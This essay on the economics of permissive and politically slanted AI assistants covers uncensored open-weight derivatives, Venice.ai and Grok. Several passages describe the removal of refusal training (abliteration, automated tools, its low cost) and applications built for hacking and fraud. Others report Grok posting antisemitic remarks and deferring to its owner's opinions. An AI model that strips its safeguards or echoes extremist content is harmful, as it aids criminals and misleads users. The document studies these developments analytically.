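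Michael Spence (1976), in *Product Selection, Fixed Costs, and Monopolistic Competition*, described the opposite problem, in which a product can be worth more than it costs and still lose money. This happens because customers often value a product at more than they pay for it, and the seller cannot use the difference to cover its costs. Dixit and Stiglitz, in *Monopolistic Competition and Optimum Product Diversity*, state that a product is worth making if its revenue plus the extra value buyers receive covers its cost.

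Suppose a permissive assistant costs $1 million a year to run, however many people use it. Two thousand professionals value it at $400 a year each and 20,000 hobbyists at $30 each, for a total of $1.4 million. At $400, only the professionals buy, and the seller takes in $800,000. At $30, everyone buys, but the seller takes in $660,000, so no single price covers the cost. The seller could survive by charging the two groups different prices, provided the professionals could not use the hobbyist version instead.

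A new product takes sales from others but also creates value that its seller cannot collect. Salop and Spence reach opposite conclusions because either effect can be larger, depending on the market. Spence's problem is most serious for products that a few people value highly and others hardly at all, which may well describe a permissive assistant for professionals. Neither calculation includes harm to outsiders. A tool for breaking into hospital computers could be worth more to its buyers than it costs to make and still be very harmful to sell.

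Small groups also suffer when their tastes differ from those of the majority. The economist Joel Waldfogel studied this in American radio, where Black and white listeners mostly preferred different stations. In cities with larger Black populations, Black listeners had more stations aimed at them and listened more. A larger white population brought them little benefit. In *The Tyranny of the Market* (2007), Waldfogel argues that wherever fixed costs are substantial and tastes differ between groups, people get what they want only if enough others want it too.

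A radio station, however, has to find its audience within one city, while an online seller can gather customers from many countries. A taste shared by one person in a thousand may therefore be enough to support an assistant, though it could never support a station. This makes it more likely that someone will serve the niche, as long as the seller can reach and charge those people.

### How an established firm can fill the niche first

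Hotelling noted that one seller can occupy several positions. Richard Schmalensee (1978), in *Entry Deterrence in the Ready-to-Eat Breakfast Cereal Industry*, explained how this can keep rivals out. A new cereal competes mainly with the brands most like it, and if it sits midway between two of them, it can expect only about half the customers in the gap. Established firms can launch enough brands to make every gap too narrow for a newcomer to recover its fixed cost, while still making good profits. The strategy relies on brands being expensive to reposition, so that a newcomer can't expect its neighbours to move aside.

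An AI company could similarly sell a permissive version of its own assistant or let adults change some of its limits. It already has the model, so the second version would cost relatively little to make. In the worked example, this version would have the same limits as the newcomer's but be worth $16 a month more to users, so everyone would prefer it at equal prices.

The company would not have to go that far. Suppose it offers a second version at 0.25 on the scale. The most permissive buyer is 0.75 away from it, an annoyance equivalent to losing $15, but the model is worth $16 more than the newcomer's. At equal prices, the newcomer loses every customer. Real users may be less flexible, since someone who wants an explicit scene gains nothing from an assistant that allows somewhat more violence. But a modest loosening could be enough to keep people whose main complaint is over-refusal.

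An established firm that fills a niche with a second product does not always deter a rival. Kenneth Judd (1985), in *Credible Spatial Preemption*, asked what the firm would do if a rival entered anyway. If the rival's product is as good as the firm's second product, competition drives the price of both down to cost, which also draws customers away from the firm's main product. The firm may earn more by withdrawing the second product and letting the rival charge a higher price. A rival that expects this has no reason to stay away, unless withdrawing would be expensive.

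In the invented market, whether the established firm's permissive assistant deters a newcomer depends on its lead in quality. Suppose again that both companies set prices freely, and that the newcomer's permissive assistant is exactly as good as the established firm's. The established firm's monthly profit before fixed costs is $2.50 for each person in the market if it keeps its permissive version, and $10 if it withdraws that version, because the newcomer then raises its price. Since the firm would earn more by withdrawing, its permissive version doesn't deter the newcomer from entering.

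If the firm's model is $16 a month better, however, it can charge up to $16 above cost for its permissive version and still keep the newcomer from selling anything. It earns $18.50 a month per person by keeping the version and about $16.04 by withdrawing it, so it now prefers to stay, and the newcomer would make no profit. With these figures, keeping the version is the better choice when the lead exceeds about $12. If a leading lab wanted the permissive market, it could therefore probably hold it where customers care a lot about ability, but would find this much harder where an adapted model is nearly as good. The calculation leaves out the lab's reputation and its legal risks, either of which could lead it to leave the niche to others.

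### What recent models of AI markets add

Economists have begun to adapt these models to AI, and some predict less variety as the technology improves. Turegeldinova, Amralinova and colleagues (2025), in *AI as a Centripetal Technology*, study two firms that use generative AI to make their products, such as designs or marketing text. Buyers' tastes lie along a line, and the standard style that AI tools tend to produce is at its midpoint. The researchers assume that greater AI capability has four effects:

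- Buyers notice smaller differences between products, so the mismatch cost t falls.
- Departing from the standard style becomes more expensive, so the cost of originality, κ, rises.
- Each unit costs less to produce, so the unit cost c falls.
- Computing, licences and tools cost more, so the fixed cost F rises.

The firms choose their styles and then their prices. Moving apart lets them charge more but makes originality more expensive, so they settle t/κ apart. The price is c + t²/κ, and each firm's profit is t²/(4κ) − F. If t halves and κ doubles, the distance between the products falls to a quarter of what it was and the margin to an eighth. F is also rising, so at some level of capability two firms can no longer both survive. Customers pay lower prices and have fewer products to choose from.

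The researchers also consider the case where customers' tastes cluster in the middle. Clustering makes customers there more sensitive to price, so the firms earn smaller margins and place their products closer together. In a version with many firms, the researchers conclude that the number of firms falls as capability rises. Their formula for that number does not follow from their entry condition, but solving the condition correctly still gives a decline.

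As evidence that AI makes products more alike, the paper cites a study of Italian restaurants, whose social media posts became 2 to 15 per cent less similar after Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023. The study supports the paper's assumption about style, but the assumptions about cost fit permissive assistants poorly, since sellers that start from open weights may be able to keep both F and κ low. Buyers may also come to care more about refusals as models improve, which would raise t, because a refusal by a more capable assistant withholds more useful help. If F and κ fall for these sellers and t rises, the same equations predict more variety instead of less.

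Many sellers of assistants choose a model that someone else has built. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) treats that choice as a game in which several platforms each pick one model from a shared pool. Different types of user score the models differently. Users go to the platform whose model they score highest and split evenly between platforms that tie. A platform's payoff depends on how many users it attracts and how highly they score its model. The game has no prices or fixed costs.

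In one of their examples, two platforms serve two equally large groups of users. The first group scores the two available models at 0.90 and 0.85, and the second scores them at 0.35 and 0.80. The platforms choose different models, so the best model available to each user scores 0.85 on average. When a third model with broad appeal becomes available, both platforms switch to it, because each does better by using it to compete for all users than by specialising. Users then have less variety, and the average score falls to 0.84.

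Wei and colleagues also find that all platforms can settle on the same model when a single type of user is dominant enough. This resembles a market in which most people are happy with a mainstream assistant. Their threshold for how large the dominant group must be leaves out the number of platforms, which matters a good deal in their game. Suppose ten platforms all offer the majority's model and each has 10 per cent of users. If 15 per cent of all users, now spread across the platforms, slightly prefer a different model, a platform that adopts it gets all of them and gains by switching. When more platforms share the market, a smaller neglected group is enough to make switching worthwhile.

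In an experiment with image generators, more competition had better results than the examples might suggest. The researchers adapted one model into five versions, each tuned to particular subjects such as cats and dogs or ships and trucks, and simulated six groups of users with different preferences. With three platforms, adding a version to the pool increased diversity only when it was distinct enough, and adding a close substitute for the leading version made the platforms more alike. Increasing the number of platforms from one to six raised both diversity and users' welfare, although welfare never reached its maximum. The theory shows that more models or sellers can fail to bring variety, but the experiment suggests that more sellers often do bring it. Counting models is a poor way to measure variety, because a count does not measure how many of them a user could tell apart. For example,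 Hugging Face, a site where people share models, counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models in August 2026.

Those derivatives exist because Alibaba released the original models, but a developer can choose to release less. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines when a developer would do so. In its model, a developer supplies a business that adapts its AI for customers, and a rival developer arrives later. Openness makes the first developer's AI easier to adapt, which increases use immediately, but it also makes it easier for the business to switch to the rival. The business also learns from experience with the first developer's model, which gives it a reason to stay.

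When that learning is weak, the developer does best by being fully open, charging a high fee and accepting that the customer will leave. When learning is stronger, keeping the customer becomes worthwhile, so the developer restricts openness. When it is stronger still, the developer charges less and opens up again, though not fully, because the customer's experience now helps keep them from leaving. The researchers describe licensed models that businesses build on, not uncensored derivatives, but both depend on how much a developer chooses to share.

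Meta made the weights of its Llama models widely available through 2025, then introduced Muse Spark in 2026 without downloadable weights. If other developers did the same, permissive sellers could keep using the models already released, and their fixed costs would stay low. But the quality lead of the mainstream assistants would grow with every improvement that the permissive sellers could not copy. In the invented market, permissive sellers lose their last customer when that lead reaches $20 a month.

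## Modified open-weight models as the low-cost supply

In practice, several people who have mostly never made any agreement with one another supply a permissive model between them:

1. A lab such as Meta or Alibaba pays to train a model and publishes the weights.
2. A hobbyist makes an uncensored derivative and uploads it.
3. A volunteer compresses the derivative so that it will run on an ordinary computer, and uploads the smaller version.
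4. A programmer builds an application around it, such as a chat program.
5. A user installs the application, or runs the model directly.

The lab pays nearly all of the cost, and undoing refusal training is cheap. Hartford, one of the first hobbyists to do it, needed about 26 hours on a rented machine in 2023, and software has since automated the work. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that what used to be a job for a senior data scientist now takes an internet connection and a laptop costing about $400. The $1 million allowed for adapting a model in the worked example is far more than the alteration alone requires. A seller would spend most of it on computers, staff and finding customers.

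### Counting the models and their makers

The security company 10a Labs traced these steps in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). Its researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and reviewed everything 15 prolific producers had published there. They then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results and remove the 30 per cent it classed as irrelevant. The remainder included 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with some merged models and training datasets. A similar search of GitHub, where programmers share code, found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. All these figures are approximate, because nobody checked the automated sorting against human judgement and the searches missed private projects and other hosting sites.

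Uncensoring models is mostly an occasional hobby. At least 1,055 people or groups released an uncensored model, and 61 per cent released only one, although the 22 most active made 31 per cent of the uncensored models, not counting repackaged copies. Repackaging is much more concentrated, and three accounts made 52 per cent of the compressed copies. The largest of the three takes requests from the public. Another belongs to a student who has converted more than 26,000 models, most of which were not uncensored versions.

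Each original has on average 2.4 compressed copies, usually in other people's accounts, so a maker who deletes a model does not take it out of circulation. One producer's 192 models have about 1,800 copies, more than nine each, while everyone else's average about two. The second-largest repackager's account and its 936 copies have disappeared from Hugging Face since the researchers collected their data. The researchers believe versions of those models still circulate elsewhere but did not count them.

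After the automating software appeared in November 2025, output rose from about 89 originals a month over the previous 22 months to about 338 a month over the next four and a half. The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to 1,055. 10a Labs credits the software for the increase, but people used it for only a little over half of the new models. The other 150 or so a month still exceed the old rate, so the use of other methods apparently grew too. That growth may be overstated, because about a fifth of all the originals have no record of how they were made, and some of those may have been made with the software.

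Growth in the number of new applications accelerated in mid-2025, months before the surge in models. Programmers published about 30 a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. 10a Labs links the acceleration to the spread of Ollama, a program that installs a model on a personal computer with a single command. Ollama's catalogue includes Dolphin, a family of models that Hartford makes, and 30 per cent of the applications run on Dolphin. A shortage of uncensored models had probably not been holding programmers back, and they seem to use whichever one is easiest to install.

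The researchers classed 411 of the applications, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. They called the rest "ambiguous" and had no category for harmless ones, although 16 per cent of the applications process documents. General chatbots make up 37 per cent. Few of the applications attract much interest. GitHub users can give a star to a project they like, and the 1,643 applications have about 11,600 stars, an average of seven each.

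### Why people do this for nothing

In *Uncensored Models* (May 2023), Hartford explained why he had begun releasing altered models. Many open models at the time were trained on ChatGPT's answers and had picked up its refusals. Hartford thought this gave them the outlook of American popular culture and a progressive political bias, which people in other countries and parties had never chosen. "Every demographic and interest group deserves their model," he wrote. He agreed that limits are good in a public chatbot, but objected to them in a model running on someone's own computer, which he compared to a toaster or a car that should do what its owner wants.

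Hartford also argued on engineering grounds that an organisation can add its own limits to a model that has none, but has to remove OpenAI's values first if the model comes with them. He told 404 Media, in *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*, that he did not oppose alignment but wanted service providers to control it, so that a Catholic charity and Planned Parenthood could each have an assistant that suited them. But nothing obliges a provider to add limits, and someone who runs the model at home has no provider to add them.

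Some motives are less high-minded. Hartford gave his reasons as "for science and freedom and composability and sexy stories and the lulz", and a commenter on his essay suspected that the sexy stories were the main reason. On Hugging Face, someone started a discussion of an early uncensored model under the title *THIS MODEL IS UNETHICAL*. Most of the replies were jokes, but one person wrote that people should be free to choose their own values, and another asked why the supposedly uncensored model was still refusing requests.

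Others want to limit the power of large companies. The developer of one program that automates such modifications complained to NPR that very few companies decide what is acceptable. He fears that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will stay in power for good. He is working to keep his software available even if hosting sites remove the models it produces. Someone with that aim is unlikely to stop for lack of paying customers.

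Hobbyists get some money. Hartford asks for donations on his website, and in 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the computing used to make Dolphin. According to 404 Media, the firm took no stake or control and asked only to decide whether Hartford would thank it publicly. It also planned a dinner for the developers it supported, hoping it would lead to startup ideas. Free work can build a reputation that leads to paid work, and Hartford later made a custom model for Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models.

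A group too small to support a business can therefore still get a permissive model. The second premise of the argument, that users would together pay enough to cover a seller's costs, need not hold for every niche. One person who wants such a model can make it himself, and sharing it costs almost nothing. But volunteers make what they enjoy making or need themselves. They don't owe anyone updates or support, and users have to provide their own computers. Anyone without a suitable computer, or the patience to set up the model, needs a service, which costs money to run.

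### Downloads and users

Nobody can observe what people run at home, and download counts are a poor substitute for counting users. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, 25 of which had more than a million downloads each. The best known of these is Mistral-7B-v0.1, with over 19 million. The French company Mistral released it without safeguards, so no hobbyist had to remove them. Mistral intended it as a base for others to build on, and many people presumably downloaded it for that purpose. One person can also download a model many times, and a company can download it once and serve thousands of people.

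The researchers also searched seven directories of AI tools and found 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models and required no installation. One, the companion service Muah.AI, reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. If 14,000 people all paid that price, the service would take in about $3.4 million a year. That could support a small company using somebody else's model, but it would be far too little to develop a leading model.

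### Venice.ai

The most developed commercial service that 10a Labs found was Venice.ai. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Erik Voorhees founded it in 2024 with Jesse Proudman, and they present it as a private and uncensored alternative to ChatGPT. Venice commissioned Hartford to modify a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral, and says the result refused 2.2 per cent of requests in a censorship test. According to the model's description, reproduced in *What is Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition?* by the hosting company FriendliAI, it is the new default for all Venice users.

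Anyone can download the commissioned model for free, and volunteers have made 73 repackaged versions. Programmers have built 77 projects on it or on Venice's paid service, including at least one clone of WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals. Venice can afford to give the model away because customers pay it to run models, which many of them could not easily do themselves. The same description also appeals to businesses with no interest in forbidden subjects, through the complaint that closed providers change or retire their models as they please and break software that depends on them.

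Venice charges programmers $0.20 for each million tokens they send to its main uncensored model and $0.50 for a role-play version. Datawallet's *Venice AI Explained* puts a consumer subscription at $18 a month. In July 2026, when Venice raised $65 million at a $1 billion valuation, its revenue was reportedly running at more than $70 million a year, according to The Block's *Venice AI raises $65 million Series A at $1 billion equity valuation* (2026). The company said it had been profitable since the first quarter. It also claimed more than 3.5 million registered users and 1.3 trillion tokens of traffic a month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Venice raises $65M at $1B valuation for private, uncensored AI* (2026).

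Registered users include people who signed up once and never came back. If all the revenue came from $18 subscriptions, Venice would have about 324,000 subscribers, or 9 per cent of registered users. The real number is probably lower, because the revenue also includes payments from programmers. At $0.20 per million tokens, all 1.3 trillion would bring in only about $3 million a year. Companies usually charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads, but uncensored text sold by the token can still hardly account for much of the $70 million. Most of the money must come from subscriptions or more expensive models.

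It is unknown how much of this revenue comes from people paying for permissiveness. Venice also generates images and video, and its more than 200 models include closed ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. In an interview with GeekWire, Proudman emphasized privacy, arguing that people now ask chatbots about their health, legal troubles and relationships, and that a breach or a subpoena could expose all of it. He also said that Venice has some safeguards against abuse and illegal activity. The figures are good evidence that a company can profit with permissive models among its products, but much weaker evidence that permissive models would be profitable alone.

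Proudman hopes people will keep Venice on their phones next to ChatGPT. If they do, many of Venice's customers will be adding a second assistant and keeping the first, as the novelist in the earlier example did.

### Dependence on labs that release their models

The hobbyists depend heavily on Meta and Alibaba. 10a Labs' figures imply that Meta's Llama family and Alibaba's Qwen family each account for roughly 30 per cent of the uncensored models and copies on Hugging Face. Both companies now offer some strong models only through online services. Meta does this with Muse Spark, and the research group Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, from spring 2026, as available only in this way.

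Hobbyists have switched sources before. Models of Chinese origin rose from 1 per cent of new uncensored releases in early 2024 to 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, and have since stayed close to half. 10a Labs thinks hobbyists turned to Qwen because it was popular and easy to get, not because they preferred Chinese models. If so, they can switch again whenever a lab stops publishing models, as long as another still publishes good ones. Several did in 2026, including Google, Z.ai and Moonshot. But a few companies decide whether to publish, and volunteers could not pay for the training themselves.

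Licences give a lab little control over a model it has published. Lin and colleagues found that at least a quarter of the uncensored models behind the web applications were being used in breach of their licences. A licence may deter a company with a reputation and assets to lose, but it is unlikely to stop an anonymous hobbyist.

### How far behind the models are

In the invented market, the permissive seller's share depended heavily on the mainstream assistant's lead in ability. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index of ability. In May 2026 it reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on the index. Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart, so a lag of a few months can mean a considerable difference in quality.

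Open models may lag further behind on unfamiliar problems. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimates the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Part of the difference may be that labs can prepare their models for questions they have seen. According to the newsletter Interconnects, open models are far closer to the leading models than many people expected, but less reliable in practice, especially with long documents and long tasks.

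Some computer security customers want the most capable model they can get. In this field, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Epoch AI estimated six to seven months in October 2026. AISI sees this lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before anyone has the same abilities without safeguards.

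A model that trails the frontier can still be dangerous, because last spring's best model is good enough for some attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users.

Most hobbyists, however, work with models much weaker than the best open ones. In the 10a Labs survey, 41 per cent of the entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which suits a laptop or a home graphics card. Moonshot's Kimi-K3 has 2.8 trillion, at least 350 times as many (scaling01, blog post, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run at home matched the leading models from a year or less earlier. A company that rents computers can stay closer to the frontier, as Abliteration did when it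 altered GLM-5.3, but it needs customers to cover the rental cost.

Removing refusals, often by a method called abliteration, seems to reduce measured ability only slightly. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared 42 altered models with their originals. The average change in test scores ranged from a loss of 4.2 percentage points to a gain of 0.9. Over-refusal also fell in 41 of the 42 models, an improvement that a large share of dissatisfied users want.

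Test scores can miss other changes. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) used a decision-making task that gave the models nothing to refuse, and the unaltered versions completed all 10,800 of their decisions without refusing. The altered versions still decided differently. The one based on a Google model became less confident than its original, while the one based on a Qwen model became more confident. A reader of erotica would probably never notice the difference, but a company that lets such a model act on its behalf would need to test the altered version separately, because the company cannot assume that only the refusals have changed.

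## Assistants marketed as "anti-woke"

Some companies market AI assistants to people who find ChatGPT and its rivals too progressive, or too timid about subjects such as immigration and gender. The largest is Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in 2023. The social networks Gab and Truth Social offer smaller ones.

Giving a model a political slant costs very little. In early 2023 the researcher David Rozado retrained an OpenAI model to give conservative answers, named it RightWingGPT and estimated the computing cost at less than $300. Whether such an assistant can make money therefore depends mainly on how many people choose an assistant for its politics and how much quality they will give up for those politics.

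### What newspapers suggest

Economists have long asked whether slanted news comes from readers or from owners. In *The Market for News* (2005), Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer assumed that readers dislike distortion but also dislike news that contradicts their beliefs. Suppose that the facts of a story sit at d on a left–right scale, a reader's belief sits at b, and the newspaper adds slant s. The reader's displeasure is

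χs² + φ(d + s − b)²,

where χ is the strength of the dislike of distortion and φ the strength of the dislike of contradiction. The slant that displeases the reader least is s = φ(b − d)/(χ + φ). If the facts are at 0, the belief is at 10 and the two dislikes are equally strong, the reader is happiest with a story at 5.

When all readers share one belief, two newspapers slant the news just as much as one would, and competition only lowers the price. When beliefs are spread evenly from −10 to 10, a single newspaper that serves everyone aims at the middle, but two competing newspapers aim at −15 and 15, positions more extreme than any reader's. They move apart because distance reduces price competition between them, as d'Aspremont and his co-authors explained. By this logic, a paid partisan assistant could be a sensible business, and it might be more extreme than most of its customers.

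In *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro searched the 2005 Congressional Record for phrases that one party used far more than the other, such as "death tax", a Republican name for the tax on inherited estates. They counted these phrases in more than 400 American daily newspapers and compared each paper's language with the politics of the places where it sold. Readers' preferences explained about 20 per cent of the variation in slant, and the identity of the owner explained far less. Once they allowed for location, papers with the same owner were hardly more alike than papers with different owners.

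Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain found that local television stations that the Sinclair Broadcast Group bought in 2017 moved to the right and covered more national politics, and lost some viewers as a result. An owner who will accept a smaller audience can evidently impose a slant that the audience did not ask for.

An AI company's owner can change its product's political slant more easily than a newspaper's owner can, because a few lines in a system prompt can change every answer at once, with no editors to persuade. But unlike a newspaper, an assistant can give each user a different answer. A conservative who wants conservative arguments can ask ChatGPT for them, so a separate conservative assistant has less to offer than a conservative newspaper did.

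### Grok and its owner

In April 2023, Musk told the television host Tucker Carlson that OpenAI was making its models politically correct, and proposed a "maximum truth-seeking AI" instead. xAI released Grok that November to paying subscribers of X, Musk's social network. In the launch announcement, xAI promised a "rebellious streak" and answers to "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems", so it was selling both a tone and fewer refusals. Within weeks, users complained that Grok sounded as progressive as its rivals. Musk blamed the web pages it was trained on and promised to make it more politically neutral.

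Several later changes to Grok followed Musk's interests more closely than any obvious demand from customers. In February 2025, Grok was blocking results that said Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). That July, a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it named misinformation. Musk apologised for an "idiotic response", and by the next day Grok was naming low birth rates, one of his favourite subjects. The New York Times, which described this exchange, also compared the May and July 2025 versions of Grok on a set of political questions. The answers had moved right on more than half of the questions and left on about a third, mostly social questions.

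The worst episode came the same month. xAI had added an instruction telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok's account on X posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, withdrew the instruction and apologised, saying that a code change, active for 16 hours, had led Grok to echo extremist posts by X users. Days later, people noticed that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a contentious question, and xAI changed its instructions again. Probably few customers wanted either behaviour.

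Gentzkow and Shapiro's finding about newspaper owners transfers poorly to Grok. Those owners could seldom afford to ignore their readers for long, but Musk could afford to ignore Grok's users because other money kept xAI going. SpaceX, the rocket company that has since absorbed xAI, lost $6.4 billion on AI in 2025 and another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. Musk will also control board elections through his holdings, which include a class of shares with ten votes each, according to SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public.

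### Measured differences from rivals

Grok's promise to answer what others refuse gives it only a small advantage on political questions. Anthropic tested several models in 2025 with requests from opposite political sides, and eWeek's *Anthropic* gives the refusal rates as close to zero for Grok 4, 3 to 5 per cent for Claude models and 9 per cent for Meta's Llama 4. Someone switching from Claude to Grok would have avoided at most one refusal in every 20 such requests. Anthropic also scored how evenly each model treated the two sides. Fortune (2025) reported 97 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. Anthropic designed the test and trains Claude to treat both sides evenly, but it had no reason to favour Grok.

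Tests of political lean agree that Grok differs from its rivals and disagree about where it stands:

- In July 2025, Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs* placed all four models it compared left of centre, with Grok and Claude Opus 4 closest to neutral. Grok was the most likely to disagree with the others and to take extreme positions.
- Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, put eight models through 20 role-played dilemmas on a scale from −100 for the right to 100 for the left. Seven averaged between 25 and 39. Grok averaged −8, but its answers varied so much that this could be chance.
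- *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, a 2026 study of 107 proposals from the Swedish election, found Grok's pattern of positions the least like those of five other models. On a scale from −2 to 2, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) puts Grok at −0.5 on introducing a third legal gender and the other models at 0.8 on average.
- In June 2026 the Washington Post checked whether models gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. Grok leaned left more often than right, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. So did Arya, the assistant that Gab sells to conservatives.

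Differences in method explain some of the disagreement. The Post judged which arguments a model presented, while Khetan and Khetan judged how it behaved under pressure to take a side, and they used different versions of Grok. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, a LessWrong post, points out that the centre of a political quiz may not match the centre of any real electorate, and that models from a single company can score quite differently from one another.

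Grok's tone may set it apart from other assistants more reliably than its opinions do. Khetan and Khetan had three other models rate the moral certainty of each reply out of 20, and Grok averaged 17.9 against 10.0 for Claude. One of the three judges was a version of Grok, but the judges largely agreed. Users who call Grok less "woke" may partly mean that it sounds more certain.

xAI's slant shows more clearly in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that its model writes. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares its biographies of 1,022 American politicians with Wikipedia's, using software that rates the political leaning of text. Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans were further to the right on average, and its biographies of Democrats were about where Wikipedia's were. An encyclopedia is closer to a newspaper than a chatbot is, since every reader gets the same article whether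 or not they asked for an opinion.

### What agreement is worth to users

If political character sells, people should like answers that take their side much more than balanced ones. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 7,434 Americans, using questions from the discussion site Reddit on 20 divisive issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. Five models answered in their usual way. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, also wrote answers from each side's point of view and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side. Participants stated their position on an issue, read one answer without knowing which model wrote it, and rated it. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

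| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, usual | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, usual | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, usual | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama, usual | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, usual | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Liberals and conservatives approved of Grok about equally, making it the only model in the study without a liberal lean. This was because liberals liked it less than the other models, while conservatives liked it no more than the others, rating it the same as GPT and below Claude. On 19 of the 20 issues, another answer in the study pleased one side more than Grok's did without pleasing the other side less.

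Answers that took a reader's side raised that reader's approval by only 0.06 compared with balanced answers, and lowered approval among readers on the other side by 0.21. An assistant that always argued for one side would get higher average approval than a balanced one only if at least 78 per cent of its users were on that side. A partisan seller can meet that condition by attracting only people who agree with it, but it offers them a small improvement over a balanced assistant, so a mainstream lab that improved its balanced answers could win most of them back. The improvement is larger on a few subjects, such as abortion. Conservatives' approval of the balanced answer on abortion was 26 per cent lower than for an answer on their side, apparently because some people object to seeing the other side presented at all.

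Among conservative answers, conservatives liked GPT's best, even though GPT's usual answers lean furthest left. OpenAI can already serve conservatives with only a request or a setting.

Participants rated single answers, paid nothing for them, and did not see the name Grok. Some people may choose Grok because they like Musk or distrust OpenAI, regardless of its answers. Conservative raters did not prefer Grok's answers, but the results leave open whether conservatives prefer its brand.

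### Who uses Grok and who pays

SpaceX's filing reported about 117 million users of Grok features in March 2026, up from 89 million at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March*, 2026). Much of that audience came from X, where Grok is built in. Social Media Today calculates that about 21 per cent of X's 550 million users used it. A new company with the same assistant but no social network could not expect nearly as many users.

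Grok's popularity outside X is harder to judge. In January 2026 it had the second-largest daily audience of any chatbot app in the world, but by April it was fifth. *Elon Musk's Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (Aaj News, 2026), citing estimates by the analytics firm Similarweb, reports that its daily app users fell from 13.9 million to 12.2 million between March and April and that its web use also fell. However, its monthly app users in the United States grew by 117 per cent in a year, according to *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (Constantin, 2026).

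Few of Grok's users pay for it. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Top analyst*, counts 1.9 million subscribers to its paid plans, or 1.6 per cent of its users, compared with roughly 5 per cent for ChatGPT in 2025. Among businesses tracked by the payments company Ramp, 3 per cent had adopted xAI's products, compared with 40 per cent for Anthropic's and 40 per cent for OpenAI's. Keith Snyder, an analyst quoted in the same article, thinks so few users pay for Grok because competitors' models are better at everything. This is the quality lead, D, from the worked example, and it matters most to business customers.

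Grok and X subscriptions together brought in about $365 million in 2025, according to Chowdhry's *SpaceX*. The AI business lost more than 17 times that amount that year, mostly because training and running leading models is expensive. Grok's losses are therefore weak evidence about whether a political assistant adapted from someone else's model would be profitable.

xAI's best results with paying customers have come from a product with little connection to politics. Grok Bot, launched in August 2026, is an agent that browses websites, drafts emails and processes invoices. By early October it had 800,000 paid weekly users, double the September figure, and SpaceX named businesses as the fastest-growing group, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Grok Bot is growing fast*. On 1 November Musk wrote that the cost of serving it had been "unsustainably high relative to revenue". SpaceX's AI division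 did make an operating profit of $431 million that quarter, but much of its revenue growth came from renting computers to Anthropic and Google.

In October Musk also announced that Grok Bot would use whichever model suited a task best, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Constantin, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*, 2026). If customers were paying mainly for Grok's character, replacing its model with a competitor's would remove what they had bought. Musk evidently expects them to care more about how well it does tasks such as invoicing.

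### How much of Grok's traffic is sexual

In June 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that two people who had worked at xAI estimated that pornographic images and videos, adult role-play and similar material made up well over half of Grok's traffic (quoted in Gruber 2026). Herald Business adds that people sent sexual requests even to Grok's coding model, apparently because it was cheaper.

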